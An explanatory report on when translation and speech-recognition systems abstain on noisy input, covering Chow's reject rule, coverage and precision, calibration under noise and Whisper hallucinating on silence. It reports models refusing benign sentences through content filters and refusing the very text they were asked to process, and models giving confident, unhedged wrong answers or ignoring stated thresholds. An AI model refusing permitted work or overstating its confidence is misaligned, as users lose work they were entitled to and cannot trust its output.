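# When a translation system should abstain: selective prediction, noisy input, and the trade-off between precision and recall

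## What it means for a translation system to abstain

Much of the text and speech that machine translation systems receive is damaged, such as a voice message recorded beside a road, a photocopy of a photocopy, or a parchment with a hole in it. A source is called "noisy input" when it is partly missing, garbled or masked, so that it is no longer clear what the speaker or writer said. The system can deliver its best guess anyway, or it can abstain, which means withholding output for the doubtful part or for the whole input. Abstaining avoids some of the mistakes that guessing would introduce, but it also loses some passages that the system would have got right. Automatic speech recognition (ASR, the conversion of speech to text) and the restoration of ancient texts involve the same choice, and much of the best evidence comes from them.

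### One damaged sentence, five outputs

Suppose a clinic leaves a patient a voice message in German, and a cough covers one word: "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten [cough] dem Essen ein" ("Take the tablets [cough] the meal"). The covered word could be *vor* (before) or *nach* (after). Both are one syllable long and fit the grammar, and the rest of the message gives no clue as to which was said. A system translating into English has five options.

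| Kind of output | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Best guess | Take the tablets before the meal. |
| Flagged guess | Take the tablets before (?) the meal. |
| Marked gap | Take the tablets [inaudible] the meal. |
| Silent omission | Take the tablets. |
| Refusal of the whole sentence | [Sentence unreadable] |

The best guess is the most useful of these if the word was *vor*, but if it was *nach*, the patient follows a wrong instruction with no reason to doubt it. The flagged guess gives the patient the same words and a reason to ring the clinic. With a marked gap, the patient also knows to ring and what to ask, but not which word was more likely. The harm from silent omission is easy to underestimate because "Take the tablets" contains no false word, yet the patient comes away thinking that the timing doesn't matter. Refusing to translate the sentence reveals the damage but also discards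 seven readable words.

A translation system abstains when it leaves a marked gap, silently omits something or refuses to translate, because each of these withholds something from the reader. Usage varies on whether a guess flagged as uncertain also counts. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in large language models (the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots), treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty.

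A flag is useful only if it tends to mark wrong guesses, and the hedges that language models write unprompted do this poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers to questions carried no hedge at all. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge carries some information, but hedging scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Some of the questions left out what they were about, which is fairly similar to speech in which a cough hides the crucial word. Models that answered those anyway were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 27 of 471 such answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption before answering. The exact figures may not carry over from questions to translation, but they suggest that a useful flag has to come from a measured score rather than the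 model's own phrasing.

### Why a sequence model produces something by default

Left alone, nearly every translation system delivers the unflagged best guess. The reason lies in how sequence models (models that turn one string of symbols into another) generate text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, describe the standard design. Software first splits the source into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder converts the source tokens into arrays of numbers. A decoder then produces the translation one token at a time: at each step it takes in the encoded source and the tokens produced so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole translation y₁…yₘ of a source x is the product of these steps:

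P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, repeatedly appends the most probable next token. Beam search, which is more common for translation, keeps several partial translations (usually five to ten) and normally returns the one with the best overall score. Either way, generation continues until the decoder outputs a special end token.

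This procedure has no way to output "can't tell". Suppose the decoder assigns 0.40 to "before" and 0.38 to "after" at the covered word. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it outputs "before", just as it would at 0.99. Every later token then builds on "before", and the finished sentence reads smoothly, without showing that the two probabilities were close.

Training also discourages abstention. Translation models learn from source sentences paired with complete translations, so they see few if any cases where the right output is a gap. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing both reward language models for guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can raise the score but not lower it.

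Speech recognition offers a clear test of abstention, because researchers can give a system audio with no speech in it, where the only correct output is nothing. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open speech recogniser, on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other non-speech sound. All three OpenAI versions in the test produced some output for every clip. Sometimes that was only a full stop, but large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of the room-tone clips and 97.0% of the music clips. An earlier and much larger experiment, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), found text with letters or numbers in 40.3% of about 301,000 runs.

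Developers can reduce this tendency through training. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, a system trained to register uncertainty in the signal produced text for 4.5% of noise-only files, against 25.2% to 35.5% for four other recognisers. But the quietest model in Zolkepli's comparison, a Malay version trained partly on non-speech audio, had learned to output less of everything rather than to recognise when there was nothing to transcribe. It produced text for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it also recovered just 41.1% of the phrases that the audio did contain, against 69.8% for large-v3.

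### Where the noise comes from

Acoustic noise includes coughs, traffic and bad phone lines. Its effect is difficult to isolate because much of what makes audio hard for a recogniser isn't noise in this ordinary sense. Zolkepli measured large-v3's word error rate (roughly, mistakes per hundred words of a human transcript) at 3.5% on clean recordings of read English and 34.5% on speech mixed with noise. But the same model scored 31.8% on everyday Malaysian speech with no noise added.

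Recognition errors become a separate kind of noise in a two-stage system, where a recogniser produces text and a translator works from it. If the recogniser has already output *vor*, the translator receives an intact German sentence with no trace of the cough and no sign that the word is uncertain. Later stages can also make errors worse. Bui, Arafat and colleagues (2026), in *When Simpler Is Better*, translated medieval Latin manuscripts from images of single lines, in some runs with an extra model to correct the recognised text. On one line about the eye and the ear, the correction model got stuck in a loop, and the English translation began with the word "parts" twenty-two times.

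Scanning errors arise when optical character recognition (OCR, software that reads text from images) misreads pages with ink spread, bleed-through from the other side, or low contrast. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, compared two systems on eighteenth-century English print. TrOCR, a dedicated recogniser, got 0.82% of characters wrong on colour scans and 1.46% on black-and-white ones. Qwen, a general model that handles images and text, got 0.50% and 0.77% wrong, but it sometimes regularised old spellings without any sign that it had done so. These substitutions are harder to notice than garbled words because they look like the source, so both a reader and a downstream translation system will treat them as the original text.

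Typing errors are milder and very common. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected more than 40,000 real typos from Wikipedia's edit history and tested language models on text containing them in six languages. All of the models were vulnerable to these errors.

Where an inscription is broken or a page has a hole, there is nothing left to read. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty in the data, which no improvement to the model removes, from uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A hole in the page causes the first kind. Medieval shorthand may be just as unreadable to a general-purpose system, but a trained reader can expand it, and Bui and colleagues found that recognisers trained on medieval hands made up to 4.3 times fewer character errors than general ones.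 Hu and colleagues caution that the two kinds of uncertainty mix and are hard to separate in a given case. Still, a system that abstains on shorthand may only need better training, while a system that abstains on a hole could otherwise only guess.

### Selective prediction and its four quantities

Selective prediction is the standard framework for deciding which outputs to release. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. The framework has three parts: a predictor f that produces a best guess f(x) for every input x, a confidence score c(x) meant to rank those guesses by how likely they are to be right, and a threshold τ. The system releases f(x) if c(x) > τ and abstains otherwise. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) states the rule this way for language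 tasks. Other works, including Rabanser's thesis and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), put the threshold on an uncertainty score instead, so the system releases outputs with low scores. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) also fits language models into this framework, with the answering model as the predictor and the decision to abstain as the option to reject.

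In the classical setup, a system decides once per input whether to abstain. A translation is a long string of tokens, and *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) points out that a system generating text could abstain at any of them. Rabanser notes that rejecting an entire structured output may be too coarse, while rejecting parts of it complicates model design and training. Any measurement of abstention must therefore first specify the unit being accepted or rejected, which this report calls a segment. A segment can be a word, a phrase, a sentence or something longer.

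Take a source with N segments. The system releases R of them, and C of the released ones are right. Then:

- coverage = R / N, the share of segments for which the system releases anything
- risk = (R − C) / R, the share of released segments that are wrong
- precision = C / R, which is one minus risk
- recall = C / N, the share of all source segments that reach the reader correctly

Since C / N = (R / N) × (C / R), recall = coverage × precision.

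Suppose a recording has 200 segments and the system's best guess is right on 150 of them. The table compares releasing every guess to withholding 60, using either a confidence score that ranks guesses fairly well or a random score.

| | Released | Right | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 200 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Withhold 60, useful score | 140 | 126 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
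| Withhold 60, random score | 140 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.525 |

With the useful score, the system withholds 36 errors and 24 correct segments. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does compared with a gap. With the random score, the system withholds 45 correct segments and precision doesn't change. Raising the threshold can never increase recall if the guesses stay the same. It increases precision only if the score ranks right guesses above wrong ones often enough. This trade-off is usually shown with a risk-coverage curve, which plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

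These quantities do not capture some things that matter a great deal to the patient with the tablets. If each of the eight German words counts as a segment, a translation with a marked gap gets seven right, for a recall of 7/8 and a precision of 1. A wrong guess in place of the gap has the same recall but a precision of 7/8, so the dangerous mistake counts as only one wrong word in eight. "Take the tablets" drops three words and gets the other five right, so its precision is 1 even though it misleads. Coverage falls by the same amount whether or not the reader can see that something is missing.

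### Two other uses of "precision" and "recall"

In metrics that compare a translation with a reference (here, a human translation of the same source), precision and recall often measure word overlap. Precision is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the output. If the reference is "Take the tablets after the meal" and the system writes "before" instead of "after", five of the six words match, so precision and recall are both 5/6. Under the definitions above, with the whole sentence as one segment, precision would be zero.

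Precision and recall also describe tools that look for errors. *Common Corpus* (2025) presents one, OCRerrcr, that marks tokens likely to be scanning mistakes. For such a tool, precision is the share of its alarms that point to real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it catches. In the recording example, the system used the useful score to withhold 60 of the 200 segments, including 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Judged as an error detector, the score has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.72. The translations that reach the reader have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.63. All four numbers describe the same 200 segments, so a precision figure in a paper on this subject means little unless the reader knows what the author counted.

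### Unreadable input and forbidden requests

A translation system may also return nothing because its developers trained it to refuse certain content. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports 109 empty responses (0.55%) from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 23 (0.12%) from Google's PaLM-2 on a standard set of test sentences. A manual check found that all of them involved topics such as drugs, explosives or sexual content. The English sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" is easy to read and was translated into Polish, but it triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes the same behaviour in a system meant to find toxic text by translating it first, where the model refused the material it was supposed to process.

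Wen and colleagues distinguish three grounds for abstaining: the query may be unanswerable, the model may have too little confidence in its response, or answering may conflict with human values. Noisy input falls under the first two, which are the only ones that concern selective prediction. The third covers refusals on policy grounds. These raise questions about what a translator ought to pass on, which a confidence threshold doesn't address.

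It is difficult to tell from the outside whether a model is refusing for lack of knowledge or for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of matched prompts to compare the internal activity of six models during both kinds of refusal. The shift from answering to refusing had much the same direction in both cases, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. Differences became prominent mainly in the models' later layers.

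Damaged input can also trigger safety refusals, which are different from abstentions. In Bui and colleagues' experiments with medieval Latin, garbled characters triggered the safety filters of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used for translation, apparently because they resembled an attack or an attempt to extract personal data. The refusal rate was 1.3% with only the manuscript image and 23.9% with the noisiest recognised text. Counting these refusals as abstentions would wrongly suggest that the system became more careful as the input got worse. Bui and colleagues instead restricted their main comparison to the 1,003 of 1,383 lines that every setup had processed.

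## When a gap costs less than a guess

In the recording with 200 segments, withholding 60 of them removed 36 errors and 24 correct segments. Whether this is better for the reader depends on how much a correct segment helps them and how much an error or a gap harms them. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for rejecting an input and the general relation between errors and rejections.

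### Chow's rule

Say a right output is worth 1, a wrong one costs L and a gap is worth 0. If p is the probability that the best guess is right, the expected value of guessing is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Guessing beats the gap when this is above 0, which means when

p > L / (1 + L)

If an error does as much harm as a correct output does good (L = 1), the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 when L = 4 and 0.9 when L = 9. When L = 0, the threshold is 0, so the system should always guess. Kalai and colleagues note that some exams deduct marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT, and that candidates often know how confident they need to be before guessing makes sense.

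Different authors put the same rule on different scales. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* that takes the same argument further, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ, −τ and 0. On any of these scales the bar is

(value of a gap − value of an error) / (value of a right output − value of an error)

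so adding the same amount to all three values, or doubling them all, changes nothing. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for a bar of 0.75. That is a slip: the formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* paper.)

Suppose a system raises its bar slightly above 0.8. Each newly withheld segment had about a 0.8 chance of being right, so every hundred new gaps remove about 20 errors and 80 right outputs. With L = 4, the errors would have subtracted 80 points from the score and the right outputs would have added 80, so the change leaves the score about the same. The same reasoning explains how Chow could calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. If the probabilities are accurate, the segments that drop out at each setting of the bar contain a known share of errors, so nobody has to check them against a reference.

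To follow the rule, a system only needs to know whether p is above or below the bar, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a bar of 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. But even telling which side p is on takes a reasonable estimate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), warns that Chow's rule is no longer the right one when a system has only inexact probabilities estimated from data.

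So far a gap has cost nothing, which is rarely true. A reader who meets one may have to ring someone, wait or do without. If a gap costs g, guessing is better when p(1 + L) − L is above −g, so the bar becomes

p > (L − g) / (1 + L)

With L = 4 and g = 1, the bar falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If g is as large as L, the bar falls to 0 and the system should always guess, because a gap is then as bad as an error. In the recording, withholding the 60 segments avoids a penalty of 36 × L for errors, but it loses 24 right outputs, worth 1 each, and adds a penalty of 60 × g for gaps. If g = 1, the net result is a gain of 60 when L = 4 and a loss of 12 when L = 2.

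*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) derives the same threshold for language models answering questions, and also tries to estimate L. Language models were shown four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would have the most and least serious consequences. The paper used these choices to calculate how serious a failure would be for each of 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 75.0% of the answerable questions right, compared with 61.7% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and did better in subjects where errors do less harm. But Gemini refused 91.9% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 62.4% for Sol, and avoided more of the serious errors. Gemini scored higher overall, 0.82 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. People checked only some of the seriousness estimates, so this ranking partly reflects how language models judge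 harm.

### A muffled dose

Suppose a nurse leaves a message telling a patient how many milligrams of a drug to take, and noise muffles the number. From the sound, the system gives "fifty" a probability of 0.6 and "fifteen" a probability of 0.4. It can write "fifty", leave a marked gap, or give both readings, as in "fifty or fifteen (unclear)". Giving both rules out every other number without choosing between these two. This is a form of partial rejection, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) lists among the newer developments in the field.

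The following scores are only illustrative. A right dose scores 1 and a wrong one scores −20. Leaving a gap scores −1, because the patient has to ring the clinic. Giving both readings scores −0.5, because the patient still has to ring but can ask a simpler question. Suppose the same muffled number comes up instead in a remark about how many people came to a party. A wrong number then scores −0.5. A gap also scores −0.5, because it makes a trivial remark seem mysterious, while giving both readings scores 0.2, because it conveys the remark, though clumsily.

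| Output | Expected value for the dose | Expected value for the party |
|---|---|---|
| "fifty" | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 20 = −7.4 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Marked gap | −1 | −0.5 |
| Both readings | −0.5 | 0.2 |

For the dose, guessing is by far the worst option. A guess is better than a gap only if its probability of being right is above (20 − 1)/21, or about 0.90, and here it is only 0.6. Giving both readings is better than leaving a gap because it passes on all the information the system has about the number. For the party, the threshold is 0 and the plain guess is best, although the audio is no clearer.

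Using a single L ignores the difference between an overdose and an underdose. If the nurse said "fifteen", a patient who takes fifty milligrams gets more than three times the intended amount. The opposite mistake is an underdose, for which L might be 5 rather than 20. Writing "fifteen" would then have an expected value of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2.6. That is worse than leaving a gap, but far better than the −7.4 for "fifty", even though "fifteen" is the less likely reading. When errors differ this much in severity, the most probable reading may not be the best one to print. Similarly, the *Nature* paper notes that overstating the capacity on a lift sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. Hendrickx and colleagues describe one response, which is to set separate thresholds where some mistakes are more serious than others.

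### One word or a whole sentence

Chow's rule doesn't determine how much text a system should accept or reject at a time, and that choice can reverse the decision. If each word in a twenty-word sentence is right with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. With L = 4 and no penalty for gaps, the threshold is 0.8, so a system that decides word by word releases the whole sentence, while one that decides sentence by sentence withholds it. A system that decides phrase by phrase would release phrases of four words, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81, but withhold phrases of five, since 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. For the whole sentence to reach the threshold, each word would have to be right about 98.9% of the time.

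It probably makes most sense to attach L to the smallest stretch of text that a reader could act on, rather than always to the sentence or the word. For the patient, that would be the drug, the amount and the timing together. Deciding by sentence treats a translation with one wrong article as no better than nonsense, while deciding by word counts a dangerous mistake as one wrong word among many, as with the tablets.

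*Structured Output Learning with Abstention* (2018) describes a system that learns one function to label every part of an output and another to choose which parts to leave blank. The paper applies this system to finding opinions in reviews, where the output is a set of connected labels. Translations are harder to divide up, because removing a word such as "not" changes what the remaining words mean.

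The figure of 0.36 also depends heavily on the errors being independent. If accuracy stays at 95% per word but errors come in runs of five, so that each quarter of the sentence is either wholly right or wholly wrong, the chance of a fully right sentence is 0.95⁴, or 0.81, which is above the threshold. With the same accuracy per word, the chance would be 0.95 if errors always filled a whole sentence, and 0 if every sentence contained exactly one wrong word.

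Errors are likely to come in runs, because a passing lorry can drown out several neighbouring words at once, and a decoder builds each token on the ones before it, so one wrong word can lead to more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), which concerns the type of network behind most current language models, treats the calculation that assumes independent errors as naive and allows for correlated ones. It offers the intuition that these networks process one token after another through the same fixed matrices.

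*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) has a different objection to the calculation. It argues that errors concentrate on a few key tokens that hold a long text together. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, then

P(all right) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the rest. The number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, so long outputs are safer than the simple formula suggests.

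That argument depends on length, though, so it doesn't help when a sentence's length and average error rate are fixed. Suppose two of the twenty words each have a 0.41 chance of being wrong and the other eighteen each have a 0.01 chance. The average is still 0.05, but the chance that the whole sentence is correct drops from 0.36 to 0.29. But this is the easiest case to handle, because if the system leaves gaps for the two doubtful words, the other eighteen are all correct with probability 0.83, which is above the bar.

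### The argument for always guessing

There is a strong argument that a system should never leave a gap at all. Let it print its best guess with an accurate probability attached, as in "fifty (60%)". A reader who finds 60% too low can ignore the guess and is no worse off than with a gap, while a reader who finds it high enough has gained something. In terms of Chow's rule, the reader gets whichever of the two values is larger:

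max(p(1 + L) − L, −g)

This can never be lower than −g, which is the value of the gap.

Flagging a guess also lets the reader, who knows how much harm an error could do, decide whether to rely on it. The nurse's message may reach both the patient, for whom L is 20, and a relative who only wants to know whether the clinic has rung. A system that withholds outputs has to choose one confidence threshold for both. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties would ideally reflect real-world harm but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Flagged guesses avoid this difficulty because each reader can set their own threshold.

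I think the logic of this argument is sound, but it assumes that the probability is accurate, that it reaches the reader, and that the reader acts on it.

The accuracy of a confidence flag matters most, because a misleading flag can do more harm than a gap. If the system prints "fifty (95%)" when the true chance is 60%, a patient who correctly follows the rule of acting only above about 90% confidence takes the tablets. The expected value is then −7.4, compared with −1 for a gap.

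*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers gave models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many academic subjects, and stated a penalty for wrong answers. The models answered almost everything, however high the penalty. Wang and colleagues then used Chow's rule and each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to keep. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models, in GPT-5-mini's case from −0.54 to −0.09. But every score was still below 0, the score for leaving every question blank, so even a reader who applied the rule perfectly would have done better with no answers. The stated confidence was too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 0.91 on questions that it mostly got wrong.

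Developers can recalibrate such scores using examples with known answers, but the correction may not carry over to new material. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked open models whether their own answers were correct, recalibrated the probabilities and applied a threshold to them. At a threshold of 0.5, this method beat a simple prompt offering "I abstain" as a reply when it was calibrated on the test questions themselves. It did worse than the prompt at a threshold of 0.75 when it was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another. The same problem is likely to arise if a developer calibrates on clean recordings and then applies the flags to noisy ones.

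How readers treat flags has to be measured, but in the dose example a little inattention is enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose "fifty (60%)" is worth −0.5 if the patient rings the clinic and −7.4 if the patient just takes fifty milligrams. The flagged guess is then better than the gap only if fewer than about 7% of patients skip the call.

The output often goes to another program. A form that accepts only numbers may store "fifty (60%)" as 50, whereas an empty field may stop the process until someone looks at it. A language model may receive the flag and still make little use of it. Moon gave small open models the probability that an answer was correct and a threshold for answering, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they scored 0.037. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect,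 since at a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. The four larger models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

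A flagged guess is better when someone has calibrated the flags on similarly damaged material and the output goes straight to a person who can check it. If a dose will pass through two more programs before anyone sees it, leaving a gap is safer.

### Missing information that someone can still supply

If the nurse is still on the line, the system can also ask for the number again. Suppose that asking costs k and settles the matter with probability s. The expected value is

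s × 1 + (1 − s) × (value of the best other option) − k

With s = 0.9 and k = 1, asking about the dose is worth −0.15, which is better than −0.5 for giving both readings. Asking about the party is worth −0.06, well below 0.4 for guessing. If only the recording survives, s is 0 and asking only adds a penalty.

Context can resolve an unclear word, just as hearing it again can. If the message continues "so that's three of the five-milligram tablets", the dose is fifteen milligrams, and the system only has to wait for the end of the message to get it right. The wait hardly matters for a recording, but it is a real drawback for live subtitles, which have to keep up with the speaker.

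Weaker context changes the probabilities without settling the question. Suppose that 0.6 and 0.4 come from the sound alone, and that the clinic prescribes fifteen milligrams nine times as often as fifty. The probability of "fifteen" is then

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

The best guess has changed but is still below the 0.90 threshold. It now depends more on what the clinic usually prescribes than on what the nurse said.

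A low probability can mean either that the input is ambiguous, like the muffled number, or that it is merely unfamiliar to the model, like the medieval shorthand that better training would make readable. Standard translation models learn only how outputs depend on inputs, and Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such models can't detect unfamiliar input by themselves. A developer therefore needs a separate check to distinguish the two cases.

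More computation doesn't recover missing information either. Lei and colleagues compared four models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning made all four more accurate on answerable questions, but also more likely to answer questions they should have refused, such as those with incomplete information. With reasoning, MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60.5% to 73.7%, while the share of the other questions it refused fell from 82.1% to 57.6%.

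When the information can't be recovered, the system can only guess, leave a gap or give several readings. A gap isn't automatically the best choice. A gap in a phone message does little harm, partly because a call can fill it, whereas a gap in a broken inscription may be permanent. A historian who knows that a restoration is conjectural may also lose little if it is wrong. In that case g is higher and L is lower than for the patient, and both differences reduce the confidence needed to justify a guess.

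## How noisy input turns into fluent but unfounded text

In the muffled dose example, knowing what the clinic usually prescribes changed the best guess from "fifty" to "fifteen". Translation and speech recognition models make a similar adjustment on every input, because they learn in training which outputs are common. The adjustment hardly matters when the input is clear. As noise hides more of the source, the output shifts towards what was common in the training data, but it reads just as smoothly.

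### Weak evidence and the pull of the common phrase

Bayes' rule describes this drift. For a source x and a possible output y,

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × P(y)

P(y), the prior, is how common the output y is before looking at the source. P(x | y) is how likely the source x is to sound or look as it does if y is the right output. The sign ∝ means the products still need scaling so that the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1.

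Suppose a receptionist's message gives the day of an appointment, which can only be Monday or Sunday. In the training data, 0.7 of such messages have Monday and 0.3 have Sunday. This receptionist says "Sunday". On a clear line, the sound is 20 times as likely to come from "Sunday" as from "Monday", so the probability of Sunday is

(0.3 × 20) / (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.90

On a bad line, the sound might favour Sunday by only 1.2 to 1.

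| Evidence for Sunday | Probability of Sunday | The system writes | Confidence in that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 (clear line) | 0.90 | Sunday | 0.90 |
| 1.2 to 1 (bad line) | 0.34 | Monday | 0.66 |
| 1 to 1 (nothing audible) | 0.30 | Monday | 0.70 |

On the bad line, the output changes from right to wrong, although the sound still slightly favours Sunday. The evidence has to favour Sunday by more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, to overcome the prior. Whenever it is weaker than that, the system writes "Monday", and people with Sunday appointments get the wrong day.

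An ideal model's confidence would drop from 0.90 to 0.66, and a system with a threshold of 0.8 would then leave a gap. But in the last row of the table, where nothing is audible, the model is slightly more confident than on the bad line. If 99% of appointments were on Mondays, it could print "Monday" with a confidence of 0.99 when the only sound was a cough. That confidence would be well calibrated and the output nearly always right, but the source would still not support it.

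Neural models learn P(y | x) directly from examples instead of carrying out this calculation in two steps. There is good reason, then, to expect them to follow Bayes' rule only on input that resembles those examples, which badly damaged input does not. On ordinary text they can come close. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that translation models were well calibrated on individual tokens.

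### Confidence that doesn't fall far enough

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested how confidence changes with noise. They mixed 400 English sentences, at 29 noise levels, with artificial noise that had the frequencies and rhythm of speech but no words. They ran a medium-sized English version of Whisper on the noisy audio and compared its confidence in each token with whether the token was right.

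The noise levels are in decibels. At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally powerful, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. To get the expected calibration error, Huo and colleagues sorted tokens into ten bands by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of tokens in its band. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Normalised cross entropy compares the model's confidence scores with a baseline that gives every token the same confidence, equal to the overall accuracy. It is positive if the scores are more informative than the baseline and negative if they are worse. The last column gives the share of all tokens that were wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7.

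| Speech relative to noise | Calibration error | Normalised cross entropy | Confident wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 0.041 | 0.13 | 5.0% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 0.036 | 0.18 | 5.0% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.22 | 5.1% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.17 | 8.1% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | −0.02 | 12.7% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | −0.89 | 22.4% |

Errors rose quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but calibration held until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. In moderate noise, the model behaved roughly in line with Bayes' rule, making more mistakes but with less confidence. In the worst noise, more than a fifth of its tokens were confidently wrong, and assuming average accuracy for every token would have worked better than using the confidence scores. For example, a system that abstains below 0.8 would print "Monday" at a confidence of 0.9 even if the true figure were 0.66.

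These results come from one model and one kind of synthetic noise. Huo and colleagues also removed obvious hallucinations before measuring, so the table mostly covers misheard words rather than invented sentences. Even in mild noise, the scores weren't especially good at separating right tokens from wrong ones. A threshold that equalized the two error rates would have accepted about 25% of the wrong tokens and rejected about 25% of the right ones.

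A small add-on model, trained to lower the confidence of suspicious tokens, cut the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 between −18 and −5 dB. Between −5 and 0 dB, where the original scores were fairly accurate, it roughly doubled the error, from 0.038 to 0.076. The add-on had trained only on very noisy speech, so it seems to have learned a correction that was too strong for milder noise.

One reason for misplaced confidence may be that a decoder predicts each word from its earlier output, including any mistakes. Ott and colleagues found a clear case of this in translation. In two standard training sets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" were mostly copies of the source sentence. A model trained on one of these sets gave a very low probability to the first word of a copy, but after about three copied tokens, it gave each further one a probability close to 1. A misheard word could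 similarly raise the probability of later words that fit the mistake. The sentence could then have a high average confidence even though the error occurred at its one low-confidence word.

### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Audio without speech is the extreme case, since the sound gives no reason to prefer one sentence over another. The model should output an empty transcript, but we can expect this only if training has taught it to pair such audio with empty transcripts. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody curated Whisper's 680,000 hours of internet audio by hand. Some of the silence, noise or music may therefore have come with unrelated text, which the model may have learned to reproduce.

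Zolkepli's measurements fit this account. Besides the room tone and music described earlier, they cover 1,168 clips of other sounds without a voice. Large-v3 produced words for 89.9% of these clips, the older large-v2 for 98.8%, and turbo, which has a much smaller decoder, for 80.7%. Large-v3 also produced words for 99.9% of a further 4,421 real recordings in which a voice detector found no speech.

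Much of this text comes from a small stock of phrases, such as "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued". On the voice-free recordings, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs and 72.1% of turbo's exactly matched a list of known hallucinations. The share was only about 18% to 22% on speech from the same collection. These results are consistent with Zolkepli's explanation that common training phrases take over when the input provides too little evidence. They don't test it directly, because the list comes largely from Whisper's own earlier output, and Zolkepli doesn't test the explanation separately.

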